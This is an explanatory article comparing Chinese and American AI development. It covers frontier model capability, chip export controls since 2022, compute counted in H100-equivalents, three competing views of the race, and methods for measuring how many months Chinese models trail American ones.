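# Chinese and Western AI compared: capability, compute, money and the share given to language models

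## The two sides and the units of comparison

The United States and China develop nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Comparisons between them usually concern large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text, and often images, that can answer questions, write code and use software tools. American companies have led since the technology reached a mass public in late 2022. Analysts usually estimate that Chinese companies, which have far fewer advanced chips, are months behind. They disagree about how large the gap is, whether it will grow, and how much it matters for an economy that also uses AI in factories and vehicles. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted the sale of AI chips to China to try to keep the American lead.

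### Training, running and scaling

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what it writes in response to an input. Training sets these numbers. The developer has the model predict the next piece of text, over trillions of words, and adjusts the weights after each error. Later, the developer rewards the model for completing tasks such as programming problems. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change the weights, but it takes computing power for every word the model produces. A developer therefore needs chips for weeks or months of training, and then for as long as customers use the product.

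"Compute" can mean a stock of chips or the number of operations used for a job. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its flagship model of March 2023. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual yardstick, would take about two months to do this if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

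Scaling means raising capability by using more compute and data to train and run models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is about 24 times as many as GPT-4 took, though Epoch AI marks the Grok 4 estimate as speculative.

Some developers release open-weight models, meaning they publish the weights so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Customers can use other models only through the developer's products or through companies it licenses.

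### The developers

Five American and seven Chinese companies appear throughout the comparison. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking by a Chinese technology site, included models from most of them in late November 2026.

| Company | What it is | Leading or recent language model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco company behind ChatGPT | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | San Francisco company founded by former OpenAI staff | Claude Fable 5.2 |
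| Google | Search, advertising and cloud company that designs its own AI chips | Gemini 4 family |
| Meta | Owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp | Muse Wonder |
| xAI | Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX | Grok 4.7 |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud company | Qwen4-Max |
| ByteDance | Company behind Douyin and TikTok | Doubao family |
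| Moonshot | Beijing start-up | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Zhipu | Beijing company with roots in Tsinghua University, known abroad as Z.ai | GLM-5.3 |
| Tencent | Owner of WeChat and a large games business | Hy4 |
| MiniMax | Shanghai start-up | M series |

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American labs at the frontier (the best capability of any publicly released model at a given date) against a changing group of dozens in China. Commentators' usual contrast between closed American models and open Chinese ones is only roughly right. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. In China, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, Tencent published the weights of a preview of Hy4 under a permissive licence, while Alibaba sells its Qwen4-Max preview only by monthly subscription and has announced no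 plan to open it. Three months earlier, Alibaba had promised to release the weights of the preceding Max model.

### Where Europe stands

"Western" mostly means American here. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, although it also credits Britain for the models of Google DeepMind, Google's London-based laboratory.

The best current case for Europe is Mistral Large 4, from the Paris company Mistral, which offered a preview on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. The model has about one trillion parameters and is a "mixture of experts", which means that only part of the network works at any one time. Each step of computation uses four of 128 specialised sub-networks plus a shared one, about 52 billion parameters in all, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. In total parameters, it is larger than Zhipu's GLM-5.2 (753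 billion) but smaller than DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion), based on figures from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models.

The scores differ more than the sizes do. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads version 5.0.2 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65 points, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best Chinese model with 47. Mistral Large 4 scores 26 in its "high" setting, according to a 2 December 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page. Europe's best model is therefore 21 points behind China's, a larger gap than the 18 points between China's and America's.

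Mistral does better in some specialities. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports early results in which Mistral Large 4 beat Kimi K3 on a benchmark of legal work and scored three times as high as GPT-6 Astra, but trailed both in coding. It also says that Mistral trained the model on an extremely small cluster of chips. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) leaves Europe out of the comparison because, it argues, Europe has money and talent but has shown no serious interest in competing. That seems too harsh on Mistral, which raised three billion euros in September, but a score of 26 gives little reason to treat Europe as a third contender at the frontier.

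Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index are not comparable. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the previous version, which averages nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), mainly in English and text. The company overhauled the index at the end of October 2026, and 祁 notes that the Kimi model that had ranked fourth in the world under the old tests dropped sharply under the new ones; Kimi K3.1 Pro now ranks twelfth.

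### Export controls since October 2022

American export controls on AI cover finished chips, the machines that make advanced chips, and some components. The early steps were these:

- October 2022: the Commerce Department required a licence for sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the rate at which chips exchange data with one another. It also restricted chip-making equipment. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of its best chips and had slower links between them.
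- October 2023: the department dropped the test of link speed, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. The new limits concerned "total processing performance", which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, and that same quantity per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20 to stay within them.
- December 2024: the department added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and more chip-making tools.
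- 2025: the Trump administration required a licence even for the H20 in April, and announced in the summer that it would approve sales after all. In December President Trump said that he would also allow sales of the H200, a stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers.

The debate in 2025 was about how much selling a weakened chip would limit the buyer's capabilities. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, examined the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's flagship B300 with reportedly half the performance at half the price. A buyer could get two for the price of one B300, so IFP concluded that the B30A would give China roughly the capabilities of the flagship. Trump refused to include the B30A in that autumn's trade negotiations. The H200 exceeds the limit on total processing performance by almost ten times, by IFP's calculation.

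For a long time, Chinese developers could also rent chips they could not buy, using data centres elsewhere in Asia. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the US Commerce Department has recently tightened its rules on such rentals.

### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

Chips differ too much for a plain count to be of use. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* takes the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that a chip can perform and divides it by the same figure for the H100:

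H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of the H100)

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,980 trillion such operations a second and the H20 at 296 trillion. One H20 therefore counts as 0.15 of an H100, and a million H20s count as 150,000 H100-equivalents.

The unit is convenient but leaves out a good deal, most clearly memory. A chip running a language model has to read the model's weights from memory for each word it writes, and memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. The H20 has somewhat more memory than the H100 and reads it faster, so it is worth considerably more than 0.15 of an H100 for running models. The H200 counts as exactly one H100 because the two have the same rated arithmetic speed, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80.

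The comparison also leaves out networking. A large training run spreads over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave chips idle. The H800 counts as a full H100 even though Nvidia slowed its chip-to-chip links to comply with the 2022 export rules.

A chip's rated speed is a maximum, and how close engineers come to it also depends on the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip. Nvidia has developed its package, CUDA, for many years. DeepSeek is now moving its own code to CANN, the equivalent for Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Until such work matures, an H100-equivalent of Huawei chips will probably deliver less usable computing than an H100-equivalent of Nvidia chips.

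Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia, which rest on reported revenue and shipments the company has disclosed, and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips.

### Two kinds of lag

The gap between the best American and the best Chinese model depends heavily on the scale. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent of performance in October, the lowest on record. On Arena, people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. IT之家 reported that the top Chinese model scored 1,488 there in the last week of November and the leader, from Google, scored 1,527, a difference of 2.6 percent. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model scores 28 percent below the best American one.

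Neither percentage means much, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the leader's answer about 56 times in 100.

Time is a better unit because it has the same meaning on every scale. But scaling01 points out that "the gap" can mean either how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current level or how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier.

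Suppose the leading country releases models that score 100 in January, 106 in April, 112 in July and 118 in October, and that the follower's best model scores 110 in October. The frontier passed 110 between April and July, so the backward lag is between three and six months. Assuming steady progress between those two releases, the frontier passed 110 in June, so the lag is four months.

The forward lag is the gap in points divided by the follower's future pace, whereas the backward lag is the same gap divided by the leader's past pace. In the example, the follower needs eight more points to reach 118. At the leader's pace of two points a month that takes four months, the same as the backward lag, but at one point a month it takes eight. The backward lag is a rough measurement, while the forward lag is a forecast that rests on assumptions about chips, talent and much else. Using data from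 July 2026, scaling01 estimated a backward lag of about five months and a forward lag of nine to eleven. From here on, "lag" alone means the backward lag.

Laboratories can also have a model weeks before they release it. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its employees had had access to a version of it since 24 February, six weeks earlier. The lag between public releases can therefore differ by that much or more from the lag between the models laboratories have internally.

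### Four quantities that public debate mixes

The claim that "China is catching up in AI" may refer to the best model, the stock of compute, the money spent or the use of AI in the economy. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that American debate confuses the gap in capability with these related matters, and that many claims of a Chinese advantage mistake ambitions for achievements or resources for useful capabilities.

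The two sides' best models are compared by benchmark scores, and the gap in scores is then expressed in months. This comparison covers only one laboratory's top product on each side and reveals little about how many copies a country can run.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022, measured in H100-equivalents, is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The location of compute can differ from the nationality of its owner or user. For example, a Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia may be using compute owned by a company from another country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore separates estimates of the compute developers use from estimates of the compute they own.

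Money spent is mostly capital expenditure, which goes to lasting assets such as data centres and chips. It is a poor measure of compute because the prices of chips, buildings and electricity differ between the two countries, and because export controls mean some chips cannot be officially bought in China at any price. Budgets also include planned spending, which provides no compute until the chips are running.

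Use in the economy covers how many firms and people work with AI and what they gain from it. It can be much higher or lower than one would expect from the quality of a country's best model. A manufacturer that needs a program to read invoices or inspect welds may do well with a model a year behind the frontier, and if that model has open weights, it can come from abroad.

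## Three views of where China and the West stand

People who accept the same figures for models, chips and money disagree about what those figures mean, and most hold one of three views. The compute view is that advanced chips determine who leads, so America will stay ahead if it keeps its chips from China. The thin-lead view is that Chinese developers have kept pace with far fewer chips, so the American advantage is small and could disappear. The broader-race view is that language models are only part of the contest, because China is also working on other kinds of AI and on putting AI to use. Some of the best-known sources support a premise of one view but reject its conclusion.

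### The compute view

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, contains the fullest statement of this view. The argument has four premises:

1. Most past gains in capability came from using more compute. Talent, data and better algorithms matter too, but they count for little without enough of it.
2. America and its allies have far more compute, and China cannot soon make up the difference. Its chipmakers lack extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits, and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale.
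3. Chinese developers have stayed close by getting round the controls. They obtain American chips, through smugglers or in data centres abroad, and they distil American models, which means that they train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones.
4. Governments can close both routes.

Anthropic concludes that America could then secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In May it put the lead at several months or more.

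A shortage of chips might push Chinese developers to invent better methods, and Anthropic accepts that they do innovate. But it argues that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also require chips. As AI systems do more of the research, Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to lead to an advantage in algorithms.

To support its claim about chips, Anthropic cites a federal case in which prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asia, which the controls did not yet prevent. On distillation, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according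 to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*.

Anthropic illustrates the choice with two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened the controls and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China does not match the new capabilities of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and the United States has the leverage to bring China into safety agreements.

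In the other scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the rules, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing makes up for the difference by spreading AI faster through its economy and armed forces. Because American chips meet much of the demand in China, Chinese companies can export data centres built on older chips, along with cheap models. Anthropic warns in its introduction to the paper that China could overtake America, but in the scenario Chinese models remain slightly weaker.

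Anthropic wants a large lead partly because it fears the Chinese Communist Party would use the best AI for repression, hacking and war. It also thinks a close race would tempt companies on both sides to skip safety tests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since added that democracies can slow their own development only by as much as they lead. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer.

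The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, took a similar position in *Why America Wins* (2025). It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. Yet in its scenario China lags by only three to six months through 2028, because the lag depends on how much compute a single project can gather. If Beijing pooled two-thirds of China's chips, it would have a project with 10% of the world total. The leading American company might have 15 to 20%, or 1.5 to two times as much.

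The group also considered whether talent could make up for a shortage of chips. In its model, having 1,000 times as many top researchers makes progress only 25 times faster, because they have to wait for compute to test their ideas. A two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would therefore make little difference. This result is based on the group's assumptions about research, not measurements.

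The forecast depends heavily on timing. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive acceleration in AI in 2027 or 2028. If it comes in the 2030s instead, the group agrees that China will be in a strong position, because by then it may be making large numbers of its own chips, and it has plenty of electricity to run them.

*China's AI Chip Deficit* makes the case on chips. McGuire wrote it for the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, in December 2025 to oppose Trump's decision on the H200. He compared the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and made generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei could produce. Even so, he put Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own annual production could match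 until 2028 or 2029. Anthropic gives the same percentages for 2026 and 2027, apparently from his analysis, so the two papers are not independent on this point.

They differ on what advantages America has besides compute. McGuire thinks that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and that the American lead therefore rests on compute alone. The AI Futures Project thinks that America is probably ahead in algorithms. Qian also doubts that China has an advantage in talent, because 87 of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Selling chips to China would put nearly the whole American lead at risk if McGuire is right, but only part of it if the others are.

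Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because it sells access to closed models and those policies would hamper cheaper competitors. The AI Futures Project, which sells no models, is mainly concerned about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It would prefer that the two countries stop racing and agree on common rules.

### The thin-lead view

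The thin-lead view holds that even a large advantage in chips gives the West only a short lead, which one strong Chinese release could erase. A developer needs only a small part of a country's total compute to train a good model. Chinese laboratories have had to learn to use that part efficiently, and new methods soon spread from one company to another.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares China to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still build one excellent product but cannot make many copies cheaply or try out many new designs. By RAND's figures, China had 12% of total compute and the United States 77%, but China can still put enough chips into a few important training runs. RAND expected Chinese models to match American ones before the end of 2025.

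However, RAND does not conclude that America is losing its advantage. It compares AI systems to remote workers and argues that a country with ten times the compute can put roughly ten times as many to work in drug discovery, logistics or AI research. RAND also thinks export controls might hurt China more as training runs grow. Matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, with more electricity and harder engineering. RAND thus agrees with the thin-lead view about the best models and with the compute view about what matters in the end.

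Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 gave the thin-lead view its biggest boost. A week earlier, the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese laboratories had too little compute to reach the frontier. Then Moonshot, a start-up with about 300 employees, released a model that early testers placed close behind the best American ones. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* includes the broadest argument drawn from the release, by Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind. She wrote that the export controls and the vast investment in data centres both rest on the assumption that compute determines capability. Moonshot had built its own efficient training software because it lacked chips. She argued that a small laboratory with good judgement can greatly reduce the compute needed to make a frontier model, even if it cannot afford to serve the model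 to customers.

Moonshot ran into that second problem two days after the launch, when it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* (Liu, 2026). Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, agreed with Somaia that a talented team had made up for much of the chip shortage. He added that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad, which gives some support to Anthropic's explanation.

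Reactions in the press went further. Axios said K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, and analysts quoted in Shen (2026), *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, put the gap at "weeks". Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* reported that others saw K3 as showing the limits of chip controls and casting doubt on American technology companies' spending. The analysts in Liu's article were more cautious. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research put the general gap at three to six months. Poe Zhao, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology, thought the important point was that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 no longer looked like an exception, because Chinese progress was becoming "more repeatable". In October, the state-owned China Daily also stressed that more Chinese developers were now matching DeepSeek's advances.

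Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar doubted that K3 was close to parity in real work, because many developers of open models tune them to do well on benchmarks. Dean Ball, who advised the US government before he joined OpenAI, likened K3's coding ability to that of the best public models of the first quarter of 2026. He also found that it used many tokens, the pieces of text customers pay for, so it might not be cheap to run.

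Which view K3 supports depends on whether Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science policy, said the government had information that Moonshot did, which Moonshot denied. Sun thought the accusation unlikely because Fable had become available too shortly before K3 for Moonshot to have trained on it. Ball also thought that distillation could not explain K3's performance. K3 is an example of the second loophole in Anthropic's argument if Kratsios is right, but evidence that skill can replace chips if Sun is right.

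In June, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Fable in early 2027. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese AI developer Zhipu, replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, sounded much less confident when he spoke to investors, according to leaked accounts that neither he nor the company has confirmed. In minutes seen by Zhang (*DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*), Liang attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to compute. DeepSeek believed that it trailed the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months and got comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute. It hoped to narrow the gap to three to six months. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US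 AI*, gives the gap as six to 18 months and applies it to China's whole AI industry.

Liang thus accepts the main premise of the compute view while running the company that did most to popularise the thin-lead view. In Momentum Works' version of his remarks, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he also complained that too many Chinese companies spread resources thin by building the same kind of model, whereas in America perhaps three do. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, by contrast, China pools its resources. Liang did claim that China has a lasting cost advantage because American companies have never had to learn to economise.

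Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* reports that Zhang Chi, a researcher at ByteDance until 2026, thinks the gap with American laboratories is growing. Such doubts became more common after Washington tightened its rules in the autumn. Hindustan Times reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects its models to train more slowly and be updated later, and that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, fears the shortage of compute will worsen over the next two years.

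Almost everyone quoted on K3 has something at stake. Small Chinese laboratories must keep releasing impressive models to raise money. A founder speaking to investors has reason to present his company's weakness as something money can fix, although in this case his candour may have caused problems. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that, days after the remarks spread, DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending its next funding round. Anthropic suspects Chinese officials and state media of calling the controls futile to influence American policy. American companies can also benefit from alarm, because a strong Chinese rival helps them argue against regulation. Americans also disagree about open models. *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI* (Thorbecke) contrasts Washington's threats of sanctions with Silicon Valley's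 growing wish for open models of its own.

### The broader-race view

In January 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published the most detailed case for this view, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines whether these models can lead to "general artificial intelligence", which it defines as AI that equals or exceeds most human mental skills across a wide range of tasks. Other writers usually call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

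Hannas and colleagues argue that language models invent facts because a neural network fills in the gaps between the examples it has seen and does not store facts separately from these guesses. They add that the models reason unreliably, and that making them larger or having them write out intermediate steps does not fix the underlying fault. American and European companies have nevertheless committed to this one method, which they call a "monoculture". China also invests heavily in language models, but its government and many of its leading scientists pursue other routes at the same time. If language models fall short, Western developers may be unable to change course quickly, and China may reach general AI first. Hannas and colleagues wrote when OpenAI's o1 was new, and later models have since tested several of these criticisms.

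They cite ten prominent Chinese scientists, seven of whom name a route they prefer:

| Scientist | Position | Objection to relying on language models | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie | Tsinghua professor and founder of Zhipu | Scaling still has far to go but does not guarantee general AI | Models embodied in the world, with ideas from the brain |
| Zhang Yaqin | Dean of a Tsinghua AI institute, former president of Baidu | They compute inefficiently and do not truly understand the physical world | Combine them with physical principles and structured knowledge |
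| Huang Tiejun | Founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | They learn from static data | Add brain-inspired and embodied AI |
| Xu Bo and Pu Muming | Directors of two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | They grow by adding neurons and layers but lack the brain's varied cells and modules | Learning rules from biology, and contact with an environment |
| Zhu Songchun | Director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | They lack causal and mathematical reasoning and a cognitive architecture | AI that sets its own tasks, guided by built-in values |
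| Zeng Yi | Head of a brain-inspired AI laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Only AI that mirrors the brain's structure will be truly meaningful | Spiking neural networks |

The remaining three are mainly critical. Shen Xiangyang, a former Microsoft executive, says researchers do not clearly understand what intelligence is. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, complains that language models use too much data and compute, lose old knowledge when trained on something new, and cannot detect their own errors. Li Wu, a neuroscientist at Beijing Normal University, thinks adding parameters will never produce true intelligence.

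Of the ten, Tang, Zhang, Huang, Xu and Pu want to add to language models. Zhu considers them a dead end and compares China's progress with them to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon.

Brain-inspired AI copies more of the brain than ordinary neural networks do. Each artificial neuron in an ordinary network passes on a number at every step, whereas a neuron in Zeng's spiking networks sends a brief pulse once its input crosses a threshold, and the timing of the pulses carries information. Xu and Pu also want to improve or replace backpropagation, the compute-intensive calculation that determines how each training error changes the weights. One of the biological rules they suggest strengthens or weakens a connection according to when the neurons at its two ends fire.

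Embodied AI learns by acting through a robot, a vehicle or some other body. CSET later listed the advantages Chinese researchers see in this: physical surroundings tie the system to reality and supply endless data, and the system can learn on its own and share what it learns with others. Several scientists, including Zhang Yaqin, consider embodied AI the most likely path to an early form of AGI.

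Hannas and colleagues cite three examples to show that officials share this interest. In May 2023 Beijing's city government published a plan for general AI. Four of the five items in one section concern language models, and the fifth calls for "new paths", including embodied and brain-inspired AI. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that China must explore several routes to general AI. A month later Haidian, the Beijing district where more than 90 companies develop large models, issued a three-year plan for embodied AI.

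They also searched for research papers by Chinese authors from 2021 onwards that dealt with both general AI and language models. They found 78, discarded 15 as off topic and picked out 24 that address the models' weaknesses. Tang, Zhang Yaqin, Xu, Zhu and Zeng are all among the authors, so these scientists work on the problems they talk about in public. The team chose the 24 papers as examples, so they don't measure how much Chinese research addresses these weaknesses.

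Hannas and colleagues compare AI to the solar panel industry. China decided early in the century to lead that industry, kept investing, and now makes at least three-quarters of the world's supply. They think patient state support could bring the same success in AI, while Western companies look for quick profits. They also see a political motive. The Communist Party finds language models hard to censor, and Zhu promises an AI whose built-in values match those of its users. The report recommends that the US government fund other approaches to general AI and watch Chinese research more closely through open sources.

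Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, a 2026 essay by Kyle Chan, is more concerned with products than with theories of intelligence. Chan argues that most Chinese companies talk less about AGI than American ones and compete in three other areas:

- Efficiency. Chinese developers design models that need less computing and memory. Moonshot, for example, trains a model to work with 4-bit numbers, which take up a quarter of the space of the usual 16-bit ones.
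- Adoption. They give models away and sell services around them. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and Airbnb's customer-service system relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.
- Physical integration. Chinese companies build AI into cars, glasses, delivery drones and humanoid robots. ByteDance and ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant operates apps by itself, although such phones have had trouble getting access to WeChat and other major apps.

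Chan attributes this to necessity and policy. Export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to compete with American ones on compute. The government's "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in manufacturing, health care and education, and the latest five-year plan lists embodied AI as a target industry. Chan accepts that distillation may explain part of the Chinese models' performance. He worries that the United States is drawing its whole economy into a risky bet on AGI.

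Chan and CSET mean different things by a broader race. Chan describes China as putting its effort into cheap, useful AI. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the retired general Jack Shanahan praised China for a similar focus, CSET replied that China had not given up on AGI and was pursuing it by several routes while also spreading practical AI.

Supporters of this view also have interests. Hannas used to be the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, the kind of work the report's second recommendation would expand. His co-author Maximilian Riesenhuber is a neuroscientist who studies how to apply knowledge of the brain to AI. Zhu and Zeng lead institutions that pursue the alternatives they recommend. Tang's doubts carry more weight in this respect because his company sells language models.

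### Where the views part

1. How far Chinese models trail. Estimates from the summer of 2026 alone range from weeks to 18 months.
2. Which compute to count. The national total matters most for RAND's army of AI workers, while the largest single project matters most for the best model.
3. What the money buys. Anthropic regards American revenue and capital as a further advantage that Chinese laboratories cannot match. Chan fears that the spending is unsustainable and crowds out other uses.
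4. Why the lag is so short. Anthropic credits smuggled and rented chips and distillation along with Chinese talent, and Somaia credits ingenuity under scarcity.
5. Whether the lag will grow. The compute view predicts that it will if Washington enforces its rules. Even then, the AI Futures Project's forecast holds only if the decisive advances come before China can make enough chips of its own.
6. How much China really puts into other kinds of AI. Hannas and colleagues show plans and papers but no budgets, and the leaked minutes have DeepSeek treating video generation and models of the physical world as peripheral.
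7. Whether language models will keep improving with scale. Liang told investors that he saw no ceiling, and Zhu thinks that no amount of scaling will lead to general AI.
8. What breadth is worth if scaling slows. CSET expects other research routes to pay off, whereas Chan's argument rests on the use of AI in products and factories. Anthropic ranks the most capable models above adoption, but it concedes that China could overcome weaker models by putting them to use faster.

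## How many months Chinese models trail American ones

Most measurements from 2026 put the lag at four to eight months, and about six months is a reasonable single figure for general capability. Lower figures, some of only a few weeks, come mainly from tests that developers chose themselves or could prepare for. The lag also differs by skill. A Chinese model has led the world in designing web pages, while the best Chinese models are much further behind in research mathematics and hacking.

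### From test scores to months

To calculate a lag, analysts need one score per model. Epoch AI and the American government's testing centre produce these scores with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Averaging each model's test results would ignore how hard each test is, and every model would have to take all of them.

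The testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a simple version. For a model with ability θ and a task with difficulty δ,

probability of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task therefore solves it half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks and adds a slope for each one, which describes how sharply its scores rise with ability. Models don't all have to take the same tests, so models from 2023 and 2026 can be on the same scale.

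The frontier rises in steps, and a follower's score usually falls between two of them. From the first few test results, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, with a 90% confidence interval of 153.9 to 158.2. This was between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released 161 and 133 days before K3, so the lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. K3's score was closer to the older model's, and interpolation gives 5.3 months. Measuring the distance between trend lines drawn through each country's best models gives 6.1 months. Trend lines are less sensitive to a single release, but they are slow to show a real change of pace.

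The lag also changes when nobody releases anything. It grows by a day every day until the follower's next model raises its best score.

### Epoch AI's two comparisons

Epoch AI compared the best Chinese and American models on each day from 2023 to December 2025. It measured the lag as the time since the best American model had last scored no higher on the ECI than the best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. In December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so the lag was about eight months.

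Epoch AI later compared open-weight models with closed ones for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and reported an average lag of four months. This comparison uses different rules from the one that put China seven months behind, so the two figures don't establish that China's lag has fallen, even though nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the American frontier is closed.

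The average gap between the best open and closed models was eight ECI points. The frontier has been rising by roughly 15 points a year, so eight points take 6.4 months. Epoch AI arrived at four months because its method can count an open model as level with a closed model that is probably better. It draws random samples from its benchmark results, recalculates every model's score for each sample, and counts the open model as level if it scores higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the samples.

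Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. By scores alone, the frontier had passed that level five months earlier, on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. But if K2.6 beats Gemini 3 Pro in one sample out of 20, Epoch AI counts the two as level and looks for a later model that K2.6 might also have matched, which shortens the lag. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months, close to what the trend implies.

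Six months is therefore the better estimate of how long ago the frontier reached the open models' level. Four months is the age of the latest frontier model that is not clearly distinguishable from them in the data. Epoch AI also does not see open models catching up. It compares the four months with an average lag of three months for open models between January 2023 and October 2025.

### The American government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

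In April 2026, DeepSeek published test results that put V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, ran nine benchmarks in five domains and found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

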